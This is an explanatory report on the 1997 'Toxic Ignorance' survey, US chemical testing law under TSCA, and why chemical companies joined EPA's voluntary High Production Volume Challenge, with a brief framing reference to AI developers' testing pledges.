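# The 1997 "Toxic Ignorance" Report and EPA's Voluntary High Production Volume Challenge

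## Chemical testing law before 1997 and the basic screening tests

The High Production Volume Challenge was a voluntary programme in which chemical companies promised to supply basic safety data on about 2,800 industrial chemicals that the United States makes and imports in the largest amounts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in October 1998. A year earlier, Roe, Pease and colleagues (1997) at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, had reported in *Toxic Ignorance* that they could not find such data in the public record for most of these chemicals. Because its deadlines passed long ago, the Challenge is a useful case for judging newer voluntary pledges, such as AI developers' promises to test their models and publish the results.

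### Hazard, exposure and risk

Regulators distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk. Hazard is the harm a substance can do, exposure is the contact that people or wildlife have with it, and risk is the chance of harm given that contact. Asbestos fibres, for example, can cause lung cancer in people who inhale them. That hazard is the same in every piece of asbestos, but the risk depends on exposure. A family living beside intact, sealed asbestos insulation inhales few fibres or none, while a builder who saws through the same insulation without a mask inhales many and runs a far higher risk.

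Assessing a risk takes evidence on both toxicity and exposure, and exposure is often harder to document. *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a review by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, listed what EPA would need to know: how many workers and consumers come into contact with the chemical, by what route, in what amount and for how long, and where the chemical goes after release. A chemical that has been on the market for years may have a hundred uses or more. Nobody could measure all this for thousands of chemicals, so EPA mostly estimated exposure.

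EPA used production volume as a stand-in for exposure, since the more of a chemical there is in commerce, the more likely people are to come into contact with it. The agency already collected production figures from industry. A high production volume (HPV) chemical is one that companies together make in or import into the United States at a rate of one million pounds or more a year. According to EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2000), this threshold covered only 11 percent of the agency's inventory of industrial chemicals but 95 percent of total production, based on 1988 figures. Excluding polymers and inorganic substances, EPA counted 2,863 HPV chemicals from the volumes companies reported for 1990.

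Production volume is a crude guide to exposure. A factory may make thousands of tonnes of an intermediate and consume all of it in sealed equipment, while a fragrance ingredient made in small batches can end up on millions of people's skin. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that EPA officials thought some chemicals below the threshold might also warrant testing.

### The six groups of screening tests

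The basic screening tests come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of developed countries. In 1990 its members agreed on the Screening Information Data Set (SIDS), the minimum information needed for a first judgement of a chemical's hazards. EPA's notice describing the Challenge, *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000), divides the set into six endpoints, the properties or effects that the tests measure. The individual tests below are from the OECD's manual, as listed in *Sorting And Screening of Potential Drinking Water Contaminants* by Auer, Blunck and colleagues.

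| Endpoint group | Main tests | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental fate, with physical and chemical properties | Melting and boiling point, vapour pressure, solubility in water, partition between octanol and water; breakdown by light, water and microbes | Where the chemical goes after release, how long it lasts and whether it tends to collect in fat |
| Ecotoxicity | Short tests on fish, water fleas and algae | What concentration in water harms aquatic life |
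| Acute toxicity | A single exposure of laboratory animals, by mouth unless the chemical is a gas | How much of it poisons or kills at once |
| Repeated-dose toxicity | Daily doses for 28 days or somewhat longer | Which organs suffer under continued contact |
| Genetic toxicity | A mutation test in bacteria and a test for chromosome damage, preferably in mice | Whether it damages genes or chromosomes, an early warning of cancer |
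| Reproductive and developmental toxicity | Dosing of animals through mating and pregnancy, sometimes in one 45-day study with the repeated-dose test | Whether it impairs fertility or harms the offspring |

Roe and colleagues quote an OECD estimate that completing the set would cost between $20,000 and $150,000 per chemical, depending on how many of the studies already existed. The upper figure works out to 15 cents per pound of one year's output for a chemical at the HPV threshold, but only 0.15 cents per pound for one made at 100 million pounds a year.

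The inexpensive SIDS tests do not include a long-term cancer study, which takes most of a rodent's lifetime, or a dedicated test for damage to the nervous or immune system. A positive mutation test suggests that a chemical may cause cancer but does not confirm it, and a negative result does not rule it out, because some carcinogens do not damage genes. Acute tests give animals the chemical by mouth by default, but Roe and colleagues point out that people are more likely to inhale many industrial compounds than swallow them.

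The set also cannot establish a risk. It includes some general information on production, uses and sources of exposure, but far less detail about contact with the chemical than a risk assessment needs. In EPA's words, SIDS "is not intended to describe a chemical thoroughly", so a complete file does not show that a chemical is safe. The set is meant to help a regulator decide whether to put a chemical aside for the time being, ask for longer tests or better exposure data, or start work on controls.

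### The OECD programme before 1998

The OECD had a voluntary programme for producing these data well before the Challenge. Its members divided the world's high-volume chemicals among themselves roughly by the size of their economies, with the United States taking a quarter. Manufacturers generally did the testing under a member government's sponsorship. The OECD's volume threshold was 2.2 million pounds, higher than EPA's, and its list held about 2,500 chemicals.

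Progress was slow. Roe and colleagues report that by mid-1996 the programme had finished screening 99 chemicals and had another 223 in progress. At about 80 new chemicals a year, it would have needed some 27 years just to begin work on the rest. They estimated that completion would take 25 to 30 years, and EPA later put it at more than 30. Companies that had taken part also complained about the pace. A completed file did not require anyone to act, because the OECD left further tests and any restrictions to industry and individual governments.

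A government that wanted faster results could have ordered the tests. The United States had passed a law for that purpose in 1976.

### What the 1976 Act required

President Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) on October 11, 1976, five years after it was first introduced in Congress. *From Microbes to Men* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976) called the regulatory scheme "cumbersome and fragmented" in some respects and attributed this largely to the close balance of opposing forces in Congress. The opening pages of the *Toxic Substances Control Act* (U.S. Congress, 1976) reflect that tension. The Act makes it national policy that adequate data on chemicals should exist and that those who make and process the chemicals should be responsible for developing the data, but it also directs EPA to avoid unduly impeding innovation.

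The policy did not become a general duty to test. A company planning to make a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand and submit any test data it already had, but it did not have to run any tests unless a separate EPA regulation required them. Auer and colleagues, writing from within EPA, reported that about half of these notices contained no test data. The agency filled the gap by predicting toxicity from molecules of similar structure. European countries, by contrast, required anyone marketing more than a tonne of a new substance to submit results from a fixed set of tests under a 1979 directive.

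The Act required even less for chemicals already on sale. About 62,000 were in commerce when EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, and their makers could keep selling them without notifying EPA or testing them. A company that learned of a substantial risk had to report it, but GAO noted in 2005 that companies generally had no standing duty to submit studies suggesting low toxicity. By 1994, EPA had reviewed the risks of about 1,200 of the 62,000 chemicals, or 2 percent.

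EPA could not restrict untested chemicals on suspicion, because section 6 of the Act allowed restrictions only against an "unreasonable risk". The agency spent ten years on a rule against asbestos, reviewed more than 100 health studies, and in 1989 banned nearly all products containing it. In 1991 a federal appeals court sent much of the ban back to EPA, holding that the agency had not gathered substantial evidence for it or shown that a less burdensome measure would fail. Since that much evidence had not been enough, EPA had little prospect of controlling a chemical that nobody had tested.

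### Why EPA needed data to demand data

The power to order tests lay in section 4. Take a solvent that several companies make in large amounts and that nobody has studied. To require testing, EPA had to issue a regulation called a test rule, and before that it had to make three findings about the solvent:

1. Either the solvent "may present an unreasonable risk", or companies produce it in substantial quantities and it also enters the environment in substantial quantities or involves significant or substantial human exposure.
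2. Existing data are insufficient to determine or predict its effects.
3. Testing is necessary to develop the data.

Risk combines toxicity with exposure, so EPA had difficulty arguing from risk when it wanted a testing rule precisely because it had no toxicity studies. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that EPA needed a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that exposure occurs and that a chemical is toxic enough at that level to matter, but did not have to prove the danger. Studies of closely related molecules might provide that basis, but EPA had little to offer for a chemical without well-studied relatives.

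EPA could also argue from exposure. It could easily show the solvent's production volume, which was on file. But to call exposure "substantial", it needed numbers, such as how many people came into contact with the solvent or how many pounds escaped, and the Act did not require routine reporting of how a chemical was used. EPA could instead call the exposure "significant", but this was a case-by-case judgement that Roe and colleagues thought impossible without knowing the solvent's toxicity.

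Whichever argument it chose, EPA had to justify the second and third findings separately for each effect. It also had to publish a proposal, take written and oral comments, and be ready to defend the rule in court. Two appeals courts had said that the Act held EPA to a higher standard than federal agencies usually face.

Roe and colleagues called this a Catch-22. The label fits the argument from risk better than the argument from exposure, which in principle needed no toxicity data. In 1993 EPA adopted a policy that normally treated a million pounds a year as substantial production, and it held that once it had made the first finding it could demand whatever tests were missing. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's trade body, argued in 1996 that the Act already gave EPA all the authority it needed. Industry representatives later told GAO that EPA could use another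 section of the Act to collect companies' exposure data and unpublished studies, then write test rules on that basis. EPA officials replied that issuing one regulation to prepare for another was slow and costly. The industry's case had some merit, because GAO had twice criticised EPA for running its testing programme slowly, and in 1990 for running it without overall objectives. But even a better-managed programme would have had to build a separate evidentiary record for each chemical.

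EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that a test rule could take 24 to 30 months and cost the agency between $68,500 and $234,000. For a rule covering one chemical, EPA could therefore spend more on ordering a set of screening tests than the manufacturer would spend on running it.

EPA tried to avoid the problem by negotiating with manufacturers. From 1979 it reached voluntary testing agreements with them, until a federal court held in 1984 that such agreements could not replace rulemaking for chemicals that an official committee had designated for testing. In 1986 the agency switched to consent agreements, which it regarded as binding on the companies that signed. These usually got testing started within a year, but EPA could use them only if a company was willing to sign.

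### How many chemicals EPA had ordered tested by 1997

The published totals differ by a factor of more than four, mainly because they count different things. GAO found that by May 1994 EPA had issued 30 test rules covering 121 chemicals. Consent agreements covered 59 more, and industry had volunteered to test another 230. Roe and colleagues got their total of 263 chemicals from an EPA database in 1996. They noted in a footnote that a senior EPA official had put the figure at 550 in a speech that November, and that they could not explain the difference.

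Auer and colleagues provide the likely explanation. They also report about 550 chemicals with "final testing actions", and they say these actions include voluntary agreements. GAO's figures are consistent with that total. Its three categories add up to 410 in May 1994, and at the roughly 65 actions a year that EPA was then reporting, the total would have reached about 570 by November 1996.

EPA had required testing for far fewer chemicals. Test rules covered 121 chemicals by 1994 and only 185 by GAO's next count in 2005, so the 1997 figure must lie between the two. Including consent agreements, the range is roughly 180 to 245. Nearly all of EPA's testing actions concerned HPV chemicals, so in twenty years test rules had covered about 4 to 6 percent of the HPV list.

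Many of those rules did not cover the full set of screening tests. Roe and colleagues found that 71 of the chemicals they sampled had incomplete basic health data. Only five of the 71 had been subject to any section 4 requirement, and for three of those five, the requirement left major gaps in the health data. One EPA rule covered 1,3-dichlorobenzene, which had no data on reproductive or developmental toxicity. The rule called only for biodegradation results, and providing them was voluntary.

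## How the missing toxicity data were counted

EPA ordered tests on only a small part of the HPV list, but companies, universities and government laboratories also ran tests without being ordered to. Counting these tests meant looking up each chemical and recording which studies existed. Four organisations published such counts between 1984 and 1998, in this order: the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the US National Academies; EDF, in *Toxic Ignorance*; EPA; and the CMA.

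| Survey | Chemicals covered | What counted as enough data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1984 | Random sample that included industrial chemicals made at a million pounds a year or more | A minimum of toxicity information, which varied with the chemical's use | 78% of the high-volume chemicals fell short |
| Roe and colleagues at EDF, 1997 | Random 100 of 486 HPV chemicals already under regulation | At least one test in each of six health categories | 71 of 100 fell short |
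| EPA, April 1998 | All 2,863 organic HPV chemicals | Data on all six SIDS endpoints, health and environmental | 93% fell short; 43% had no data on any endpoint |
| CMA, June 1998 | HPV chemicals | Public data on the SIDS endpoints | Limited data for many chemicals |

### What counted as enough data

The National Research Council began with 65,725 listings of pesticides, drugs, cosmetic ingredients, food additives and industrial chemicals, about a fifth of them duplicates. As the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* explains, its committees drew a random sample of 675 substances and checked whether each had a minimum of toxicity information. The screen covered five kinds of test, from single-dose studies to studies of reproduction and mutation. Among industrial chemicals made at a million pounds a year or more, 78 percent lacked this minimum. Nelson and Upton (1987), in *Generation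 of Toxicological Data on Chemicals in the U.S.A*, reproduce the rest of the breakdown, in which 11 percent met the minimum, another 11 percent had enough data for a partial assessment of their health hazards, and none had enough for a complete one.

The committees then took 100 substances that had met the minimum and judged each available study against a standard protocol. Roe and colleagues note that their own sample was also 100 substances. But the council chose its 100 because data on them existed, so the 78 percent must come from the larger sample.

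Roe and colleagues compared their result with the 1984 figure of 78 percent and concluded that thirteen years had brought "no significant improvement". The two surveys covered different chemicals under different rules, so they cannot show whether testing had improved. The council's high-volume category held 12,860 listings, more than four times as many as EPA's 1990 HPV list, and the sample included minerals, plant products and loosely defined mixtures such as petroleum distillates. *Data Evaluation*, the National Academies' chapter on methods, adds that many companies recorded as manufacturers of a chemical denied ever having made it. The committees often could not tell whether a substance met the minimum.

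EDF started from EPA's 1990 list, which it put at 2,971 chemicals, and kept the 486 that were subject to at least one of seven federal and four California environmental or workplace laws. It drew 100 of these at random. Roe and colleagues reasoned that regulators seldom take up untested chemicals, so this restriction would, if anything, make the data look more complete than they were across the full list. They scored only health tests because adding environmental fate and ecotoxicity would have tripled the work.

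Roe and colleagues searched four databases for each chemical. The Registry of Toxic Effects of Chemical Substances and the Hazardous Substances Data Bank compile test results, while Toxline and Medline index the scientific literature. The registry had a record for all 100 chemicals, and Medline, which covered the fewest, had results for 74. Toxline also included summaries of studies that companies had filed with EPA under TSCA, so a company's study could count as public without appearing in a journal. Roe and colleagues also considered an EPA file of more than 10,000 company notices of substantial risk. It had too many errors to score test by test, but they established that including it would not have changed the number of chemicals with incomplete data.

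The team then recorded which of 72 kinds of toxicity test the databases showed for each chemical, and sorted the tests into six categories. These were the four health endpoints of SIDS, except that EDF scored genetic tests in living animals separately from other genetic tests, and reproductive toxicity separately from developmental toxicity. A chemical passed only if it had at least one test in each of the six categories. Any of nine different tests could satisfy the acute category.

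The team did not assess the quality of the studies, so a chemical with one poor study in each category passed. The National Research Council had assessed quality, and it judged that about 80 percent of acute tests did not need to be repeated, compared with only 33 to 50 percent of long-term tests. EDF's scoring therefore probably overstated how much usable data existed. Its searches could also understate the data, because the Toxline and Medline searches covered only English-language entries, from 1981 and 1992 respectively, and could miss a study that no database had abstracted.

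### Results for EDF's 100 chemicals

Seventy-one of the 100 chemicals failed. More than 90 had some test of acute toxicity, and a majority had tests for genetic and developmental toxicity, but 53 had no test for reproductive toxicity. That gap alone was enough to fail those 53. The other 18 had a reproductive toxicity test but failed because they lacked other tests.

Roe and colleagues also looked for tests outside the screening set, though gaps in these tests did not affect the score. They found no cancer study for 63 percent of the chemicals, no test of nervous system damage for 67 percent and no test of immune system damage for 86 percent. Only 32 percent had a lifetime inhalation study in animals.

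The team then examined two groups within the sample that people were especially likely to encounter. One was 47 chemicals on the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register in which factories report their releases of listed toxic substances. Of these, 51 percent lacked a complete set of health data. The other was 42 chemicals rated medium or high for potential human exposure under EPA's criteria, because they persist in the environment or build up in living things. Of these, 57 percent lacked a complete set.

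Roe and colleagues concluded that chemicals with a special likelihood of exposure had not undergone significantly more testing than others, but their own numbers indicate that they had. Each reported percentage corresponds to 24 chemicals that failed. That means 24 of the 47 chemicals on the inventory failed, or 51 percent, compared with 47 of the other 53, or 89 percent. In the exposure group, 57 percent failed, and the same subtraction gives 81 percent for the chemicals outside it. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large in groups of this size.

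As expected, chemicals on the inventory had more tests, since a chemical needs some evidence of harm to be listed. Even so, half of them failed. Regulators knew these chemicals were toxic in at least one way, but there was often no public test for other kinds of toxicity.

EDF asked Dow Chemical and DuPont, the two companies that appeared to make the most chemicals in the sample, to check its scoring. They reviewed 17 chemicals and agreed with EDF's overall score on 15. DuPont pointed to a published study that the search had missed, partly because none of the databases had an abstract of it, and EDF accepted the correction. Dow disputed the score of a chemical for which private studies existed. Dow also thought that another of its chemicals needed no further screening because it was structurally similar to well-tested chemicals. EDF had decided from the start not to count private studies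 or structural comparisons.

The review supports the scoring, but it covers a small and unusual group. One missed study among 17 chemicals would correspond to about six in the full sample, lowering the 71 to about 65, but a rate based on a single case is very uncertain. If EDF had also accepted Dow's private studies and its structural comparison, three of the 17 chemicals would have passed instead of failing. Nelson and Upton note that Dow and DuPont had both run substantial toxicology laboratories since before the Second World War, so the two companies probably held more unpublished data than a typical manufacturer.

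### From 100 chemicals to the whole list

Another random sample of 100 chemicals would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.5 percentage points for 0.71 and 100 chemicals. Because EDF sampled more than a fifth of its 486 chemicals, the error shrinks by a factor of √(386/485), or 0.89, to 4.0 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, either way. Between 63 and 79 percent of the 486 regulated chemicals therefore lacked a complete set of public health data, with a best estimate of about 345 chemicals.

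That interval does not apply to the other 2,485 chemicals on the list, because EDF sampled none of them. The share of the whole list with data gaps could have been anywhere from 12 percent, if all of those chemicals had complete data, to 95 percent, if none did.

Roe and colleagues narrowed this range by arguing that testing and regulation go together. The breakdown of their sample supports this argument better than they seem to have noticed. Even among regulated chemicals, those on the Toxics Release Inventory had complete data far more often than the rest. Unregulated chemicals probably had complete data even less often.

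This reasoning supports the claim that at least 71 percent of HPV chemicals lacked basic health data, but it doesn't support any specific higher figure. *Toxic Ignorance* gives the figure as "nearly 75%" in its summary and as approximately 75 percent in a later passage. The rounding did little harm, because it was smaller than the sampling error and the likely bias was toward understating the figure. "At least 71 percent" would still have been a better claim, because it was closer to the evidence and harder to attack.

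### EPA's count and the industry's count

EPA avoided the sampling problem by checking every chemical. In a study it completed in April 1998, the agency searched 11 public databases for data on the 2,863 organic chemicals on its list. A chart in EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* shows that 42.5 percent of the chemicals had no public data on any of the six endpoints, and 7.1 percent had data on all six. The other half had data on one, two, three, four or five endpoints, and each of these groups made up between 8.1 and 13.8 percent of the list.

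About 1,220 chemicals had no data, 1,450 had data on some of the six endpoints, and 200 had data on all six. On average, a chemical had data on roughly two endpoints. Even for the 200, some of the studies may have been too weak to rely on.

EPA's count of the whole list is consistent with EDF's extrapolated figure of "nearly 75%", although EDF could not have established that figure from 100 regulated chemicals. Four of the six endpoints concern human health, so a chemical with data on three or fewer cannot have complete health data. At most 31 percent of the chemicals had data on four or more. At least 69 percent therefore lacked complete health data, and the share could have been as high as 93 percent. EDF's figure is towards the lower end of that range.

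EDF found that 71 percent of the HPV chemicals it sampled lacked basic data, while EPA's figure for all HPV chemicals was 93 percent. The figures differ for two reasons. EDF sampled regulated chemicals, which had been tested more than most. The two organisations also looked for different data. Each used six categories, but EDF's all concerned health, while EPA's included ecotoxicity and environmental fate. A chemical with complete health data but no ecotoxicity test would therefore count as lacking basic data only under EPA's criteria.

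The results are also arithmetically consistent. If 29 percent of EDF's 486 chemicals had complete health data, that is about 140 chemicals. EPA found about 200 chemicals with data on all six endpoints. If all 140 were among them, the other 60 came from the roughly 2,400 chemicals that EDF had left out. If none of the 140 had the environmental data, all 200 came from those 2,400. So about 3 to 8 percent of the chemicals EDF left out had data on all six endpoints, as one would expect of chemicals that had drawn little attention from regulators.

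The CMA, which had defended TSCA as it stood, had less reason than EDF or EPA to find a large gap. Its study, which Environmental Defense (2004) attributes to the consultancy ICF Kaiser International, used 11 main data sources, including some that EPA had not searched. According to EPA, the study reached a similar conclusion, that only limited toxicity and environmental fate data appeared to exist in the public domain for many HPV chemicals. EPA reports no percentages from it, so the study is better evidence that the gap was real than of its exact size. The study made it hard for the industry to dismiss the gap as an artefact of EDF's methods. EPA later used it alongside its own search to decide which tests to require in its first test rule for HPV chemicals.

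### Untested, undisclosed or unsafe

The surveys measured only whether the public record contained data on a chemical. Accounts of the surveys often treat a lack of public data as if it meant that nobody had tested the chemical or that it was unsafe.

The counts could not show that the chemicals were unsafe, because they recorded which tests had been done and not what the tests had found. A chemical with six studies that all showed serious harm would pass the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) check, while a harmless one would fail if nobody had studied it. The National Research Council stated that it could draw no conclusions about the toxicity of the 100 substances it had examined in detail. In *EDF Applauds Clinton Administration Initiative On Chemical Testing*, EDF's director, Fred Krupp, said the missing tests meant only that no one could tell whether the chemicals were safe, not that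 they were harmful.

Writers were less careful to distinguish undisclosed tests from tests that were never done. Nelson and Upton summarised the 1984 survey as showing that only a small fraction of widely used chemicals "have been tested toxicologically". The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group, described EPA's 43 percent as chemicals for which "there is no toxicity information available", dropping the word "publicly". EPA itself wrote in 2000 that most of the chemicals "may never have been tested" for any or most of the screening endpoints. The word "may" keeps that sentence accurate, because a database search cannot distinguish a study that nobody ran from one that sits in a company's files.

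In comments on EPA's proposed test rule, the industry trade group, the American Chemistry Council (ACC, formerly the CMA), argued that people often misrepresented the three surveys of 1997 and 1998 as showing that little was known about the hazards of HPV chemicals. It said that the surveys had searched only electronic databases, and only for specific animal tests. In its *Response to Public Comments* (2005), EPA agreed that public databases could not give a complete picture, partly because they did not contain all existing data.

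The ACC's criticism of the databases had merit, as DuPont's study had already shown. Its complaint about animal tests was weaker, at least against EDF, which also counted genetic tests on cells and bacteria. However, EDF gave no credit for evidence from exposed people or for estimates from similar chemicals. The National Research Council had been willing to consider human evidence, but it found little or none for most of the substances in its sample.

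The surveys contain only hints of how much of the gap was secrecy and how much was a real lack of testing. The National Research Council had asked manufacturers for unpublished data. A few cooperated fully, but the total was small, and the committees believed that companies held more. In their review, Dow and DuPont disagreed with nine of EDF's scores for individual categories, five of them because of private studies or structural comparisons. These are too few cases to support an estimate for the whole list. Sponsors later submitted thousands of unpublished studies under the Challenge, so secrecy must have accounted for a substantial part of the gap.

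Whether unpublished data should count as missing depends on what the data are for. The National Research Council wrote of data it could not review even in confidence that "in an operational sense, they do not exist". EDF took the same view of any data the public could not see. This is reasonable for someone who wants to check whether a chemical is hazardous, because a manufacturer's private file does not help a neighbour of the factory, a customer or a scientist who wants to verify the manufacturer's conclusion.

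The distinction is essential, however, for anyone deciding which tests to run. A company that already has a sound reproductive study can fill the gap by publishing it, but if nobody has run one, filling the gap may take a new animal study. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, an animal rights group, feared that the surveys had overestimated how much data was missing and would lead companies to repeat animal tests needlessly. EPA replied that companies would release their existing studies because this was cheaper than repeating them.

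## Why chemical companies volunteered

When EDF published *Toxic Ignorance* in July 1997, it asked manufacturers, not EPA, to fill the gaps in testing. On July 29 its director, Fred Krupp, wrote to the chief executives of the 100 largest US chemical manufacturers, inviting each to complete the basic health screening tests on their company's high-volume chemicals by January 1, 2000. He argued that 20 years of laws, regulations and voluntary industry efforts had produced so little that the only course left was for each company to commit to a date. In January 1997, EPA had also urged more testing of HPV chemicals, but it had addressed the industry as a whole.

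### From a letter to a national programme

On December 3, 1997, EDF published the answers in a *USA Today* advertisement headed "Santa Isn't The Only One Making Two Lists". It listed eleven companies that had agreed and six that had declined. According to EDF's release, *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997), 80 of the 100 companies had replied, and a large majority of those agreed that more testing and disclosure were needed. So about 63 companies had replied without accepting or refusing. The six that declined claimed that existing efforts were satisfactory.

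Four months of private letters had produced commitments from 11 of the 100 companies. EDF was still negotiating with several others, and the CMA had invited EDF to discuss technical questions that were keeping companies from committing.

On April 21, 1998, Vice President Al Gore called on the industry to fill the gaps voluntarily. He also directed EPA to require producers to fill any that remained, according to *Facing the Challenge* (Denison and Florini, 2003). The same day, the CMA's board voted to increase the industry's testing through the OECD programme from 25 chemicals a year to 100. Krupp objected that even at that rate the screening would take almost two decades.

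The CMA then opened talks with EPA, EDF and other trade associations. It listed its aims in *CMA, EPA, EDF Unveil Voluntary Framework For Speeding Up Testing of HPV* (1998): to keep the work within a shared international programme, to be able to test chemicals in families, and to get enough time to form consortia, plan the tests and run them. On October 9, 1998, Gore, Krupp, EPA administrator Carol Browner and CMA president Fred Webber announced the result at Logan Airport in Boston. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, also took part in the launch.

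Under the framework, a company would sponsor a chemical and choose a year between 1999 and 2003 to start work on it. All testing was to end by the close of 2004, and the last data were to be public by mid-2005. EPA planned to issue a test rule for unsponsored chemicals. A chemical sponsored by February 1999 would stay out of the proposed rule, and one sponsored by December 1, 1999 would stay out of the final rule.

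EPA missed its own timetable and did not propose the first rule until December 26, 2000. It then accepted every commitment made before that date as a full one. Companies could still sponsor chemicals afterwards, but on slightly worse terms. Most had already signed up under threat of a rule, before EPA proposed one. EDF reported more than 190 companies after the first deadline in 1999, and by early 2000 *Industry Commits To Screen 2,000 High-Volume Chemicals For Hazards*, a joint announcement by the CMA and EDF (by then renamed Environmental Defense), put the number at more than 400.

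### The pressures on a company

EDF continued to name companies publicly after the framework was in place. It promised to report progress online for each chemical and company, so a sponsor that signed and then did nothing could expect to be named again. Companies could also gain public credit for taking part. In early 2000, the CMA and Environmental Defense jointly paid for newspaper advertisements noting the industry's commitments.

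Publicly naming companies did not always work. *Toy Industry Clams Up About Chemicals, USA Today Ad Shows* describes how Environmental Defense later tried it on toy manufacturers. Krupp wrote to the heads of the major companies asking them to disclose the chemicals in their products. After promising talks, the industry declined, saying that disclosure would be "misleading". Toy makers sell to parents under well-known brands, so bad publicity should hurt them more than it hurts a maker of industrial solvents. Yet only the chemical companies gave way, which suggests that they were responding to something besides embarrassment.

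Chemical companies volunteered partly because they shared a reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which people living more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between individual chemical companies and the industry as a whole. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, a decade that included the Union Carbide accident at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. A company that the public blames for its competitors' accidents gains little from being cleaner than they are, but it does gain if its trade association can get all of them to improve.

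The CMA had tried to do this since the late 1980s through Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. Webber said the Challenge was consistent with the product stewardship code and would make Responsible Care verifiable, but he announced no penalty for members who stayed out. The CMA's reach was also limited, since it had nearly 200 members and the United States had some 800 producers and importers of HPV chemicals.

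The threat of a test rule applied to all 800. EDF's account of the deal, *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*, said that companies had 13 months to volunteer, after which EPA "will order tests" for the remaining chemicals. IndustryWeek's *Environmentalists, Industry To Test Common Chemicals* reported only that EPA "may order tests", and in December 2000 EPA itself wrote that unmet needs "may be addressed" by rules or by international efforts. Anyone who knew how section 4 worked had reason to doubt that EPA could quickly order tests on hundreds of chemicals.

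Not everyone in industry followed the details, though. In July 2000, Stupi's *Curing the common chemical?*, an article in a trade magazine for environmental managers, said that EPA had finalised its first test rule on December 31, 1999. EPA had not yet proposed one. A manager who believed the article would have thought the threat of mandatory testing was much firmer than it was.

One practical advantage of volunteering over waiting for an order was that companies could share costs. Several companies often make the same chemical, so they could form a consortium, gather their existing studies and split the cost of any new ones. More than 100 consortia eventually took part. A CMA panel, for example, sponsored 14 glycol ethers, a family of solvents used in products such as brake fluid, interior paint and cosmetics.

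Sponsors also had more freedom over methods. A company could fill some data gaps without new tests by submitting an unpublished study, estimating a result from a chemical's structure, or treating a family like the glycol ethers as a category and using results from some members to predict the properties of others. EPA told participants to use categories and structural estimates as much as was scientifically appropriate. It also ruled out toxicity tests on land organisms and discouraged new tests on skin. Sponsors who joined before the proposed rule could submit detailed summaries of their studies instead of the full copies required from later sponsors.

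The last advantage was time. Sponsors picked their own start years, within limits meant to keep them from all choosing the last one. Stupi reports that no more than 25 percent of the chemicals could start in 2003. Even a company that started early had more time than Krupp had offered in 1997, when he wanted everything finished by January 2000. Some of the 63 companies that had avoided a clear answer then may have joined in 1999 simply because the terms were easier.

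EDF also compromised. Krupp had asked each company to take direct responsibility for its own products, but a consortium spreads that responsibility over many members. David Roe, EDF's senior attorney and the lead author of *Toxic Ignorance*, thought the compromise was worthwhile. He said the programme was cheaper for industry, and faster and more comprehensive for the public, "than what anyone's lawyers could have forced".

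### What volunteering would cost

EDF gave the industry's estimated cost as $500 million to $700 million, while the CMA put it at more than $700 million over six years in its release. Spread over six years and 800 or 900 companies, EDF's range averages roughly $90,000 to $150,000 a year per company. That was a small sum for Dow or DuPont but could matter to a small importer.

The estimate looks high. It comes to between $179,000 and $250,000 for each of the 2,800 chemicals, while the OECD had put the cost of a full set of screening tests at no more than $150,000. Testing all of them from scratch at the OECD's top price would have cost $420 million. Neither announcement broke the total down, so it may have included administration or assumed higher laboratory prices. It can hardly have allowed much for the unpublished studies and structural estimates that the CMA had just negotiated the right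 to use. Companies deciding whether to join could reasonably have expected to pay less.

### A model of volunteering under threat

Economists usually analyse such decisions with a model that Segerson and Miceli (1998) set out in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a company a voluntary agreement, and both know that if they fail to agree, the government may impose a mandatory requirement. The company compares the certain cost of volunteering with the uncertain cost of refusing. If V is the cost of volunteering, M the cost of complying with a mandatory rule and p the probability that the rule comes, the company volunteers when

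V ≤ p × M.

In an earlier version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single company there is always some agreement that leaves both sides better off. A higher p gives the regulator a stronger threat, so it can get the company to agree to do more.

The OECD's cost range can illustrate this for the Challenge. Suppose a test rule would force a company to run the full set of tests on a chemical, so that M is $150,000. If the company thinks the probability of a rule is 80 percent, its expected cost of refusing is $120,000. If it thinks the probability is 10 percent, the expected cost is $15,000. These probabilities are invented, as is the table's middle case, in which a consortium fully tests two chemicals in a category of five and estimates the results for the other three.

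| Situation of the chemical | Cost of volunteering | Lowest probability at which the company joins | Decision at 80% | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies already exist | $20,000 | 13% | Joins | Refuses |
| Two of five chemicals in a category tested | $60,000 | 40% | Joins | Refuses |
| Every test run on the chemical itself | $150,000 | 100% | Refuses | Refuses |

In the last row, the company would run the same tests whether or not it volunteered, so it has no reason to volunteer unless the rule is certain. The freedom to use old studies and chemical categories was therefore essential to the deal, because it lowered V and so reduced the threat EPA needed to get companies to volunteer.

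The 10 percent column is harder to reconcile with what companies did. Test rules had covered only about 4 to 6 percent of HPV chemicals in the previous twenty years. A company that estimated p at 5 percent would have put the expected cost of refusing at $7,500, below even the cheapest case in the table. Yet companies sponsored most of the list. They must either have expected EPA to be far more active after 1998 than before, or have had reasons that the inequality does not capture. EPA went on to issue few rules, but companies could not have known that when they signed.

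Reputation is the most obvious omission. Delmas and Terlaak, in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, point out that companies also use these agreements to show customers that they behave responsibly and to develop new environmental skills before their competitors do. Such benefits reduce V. At a 10 percent probability, the company in the first row would join if the goodwill it gained were worth only $5,000 per chemical.

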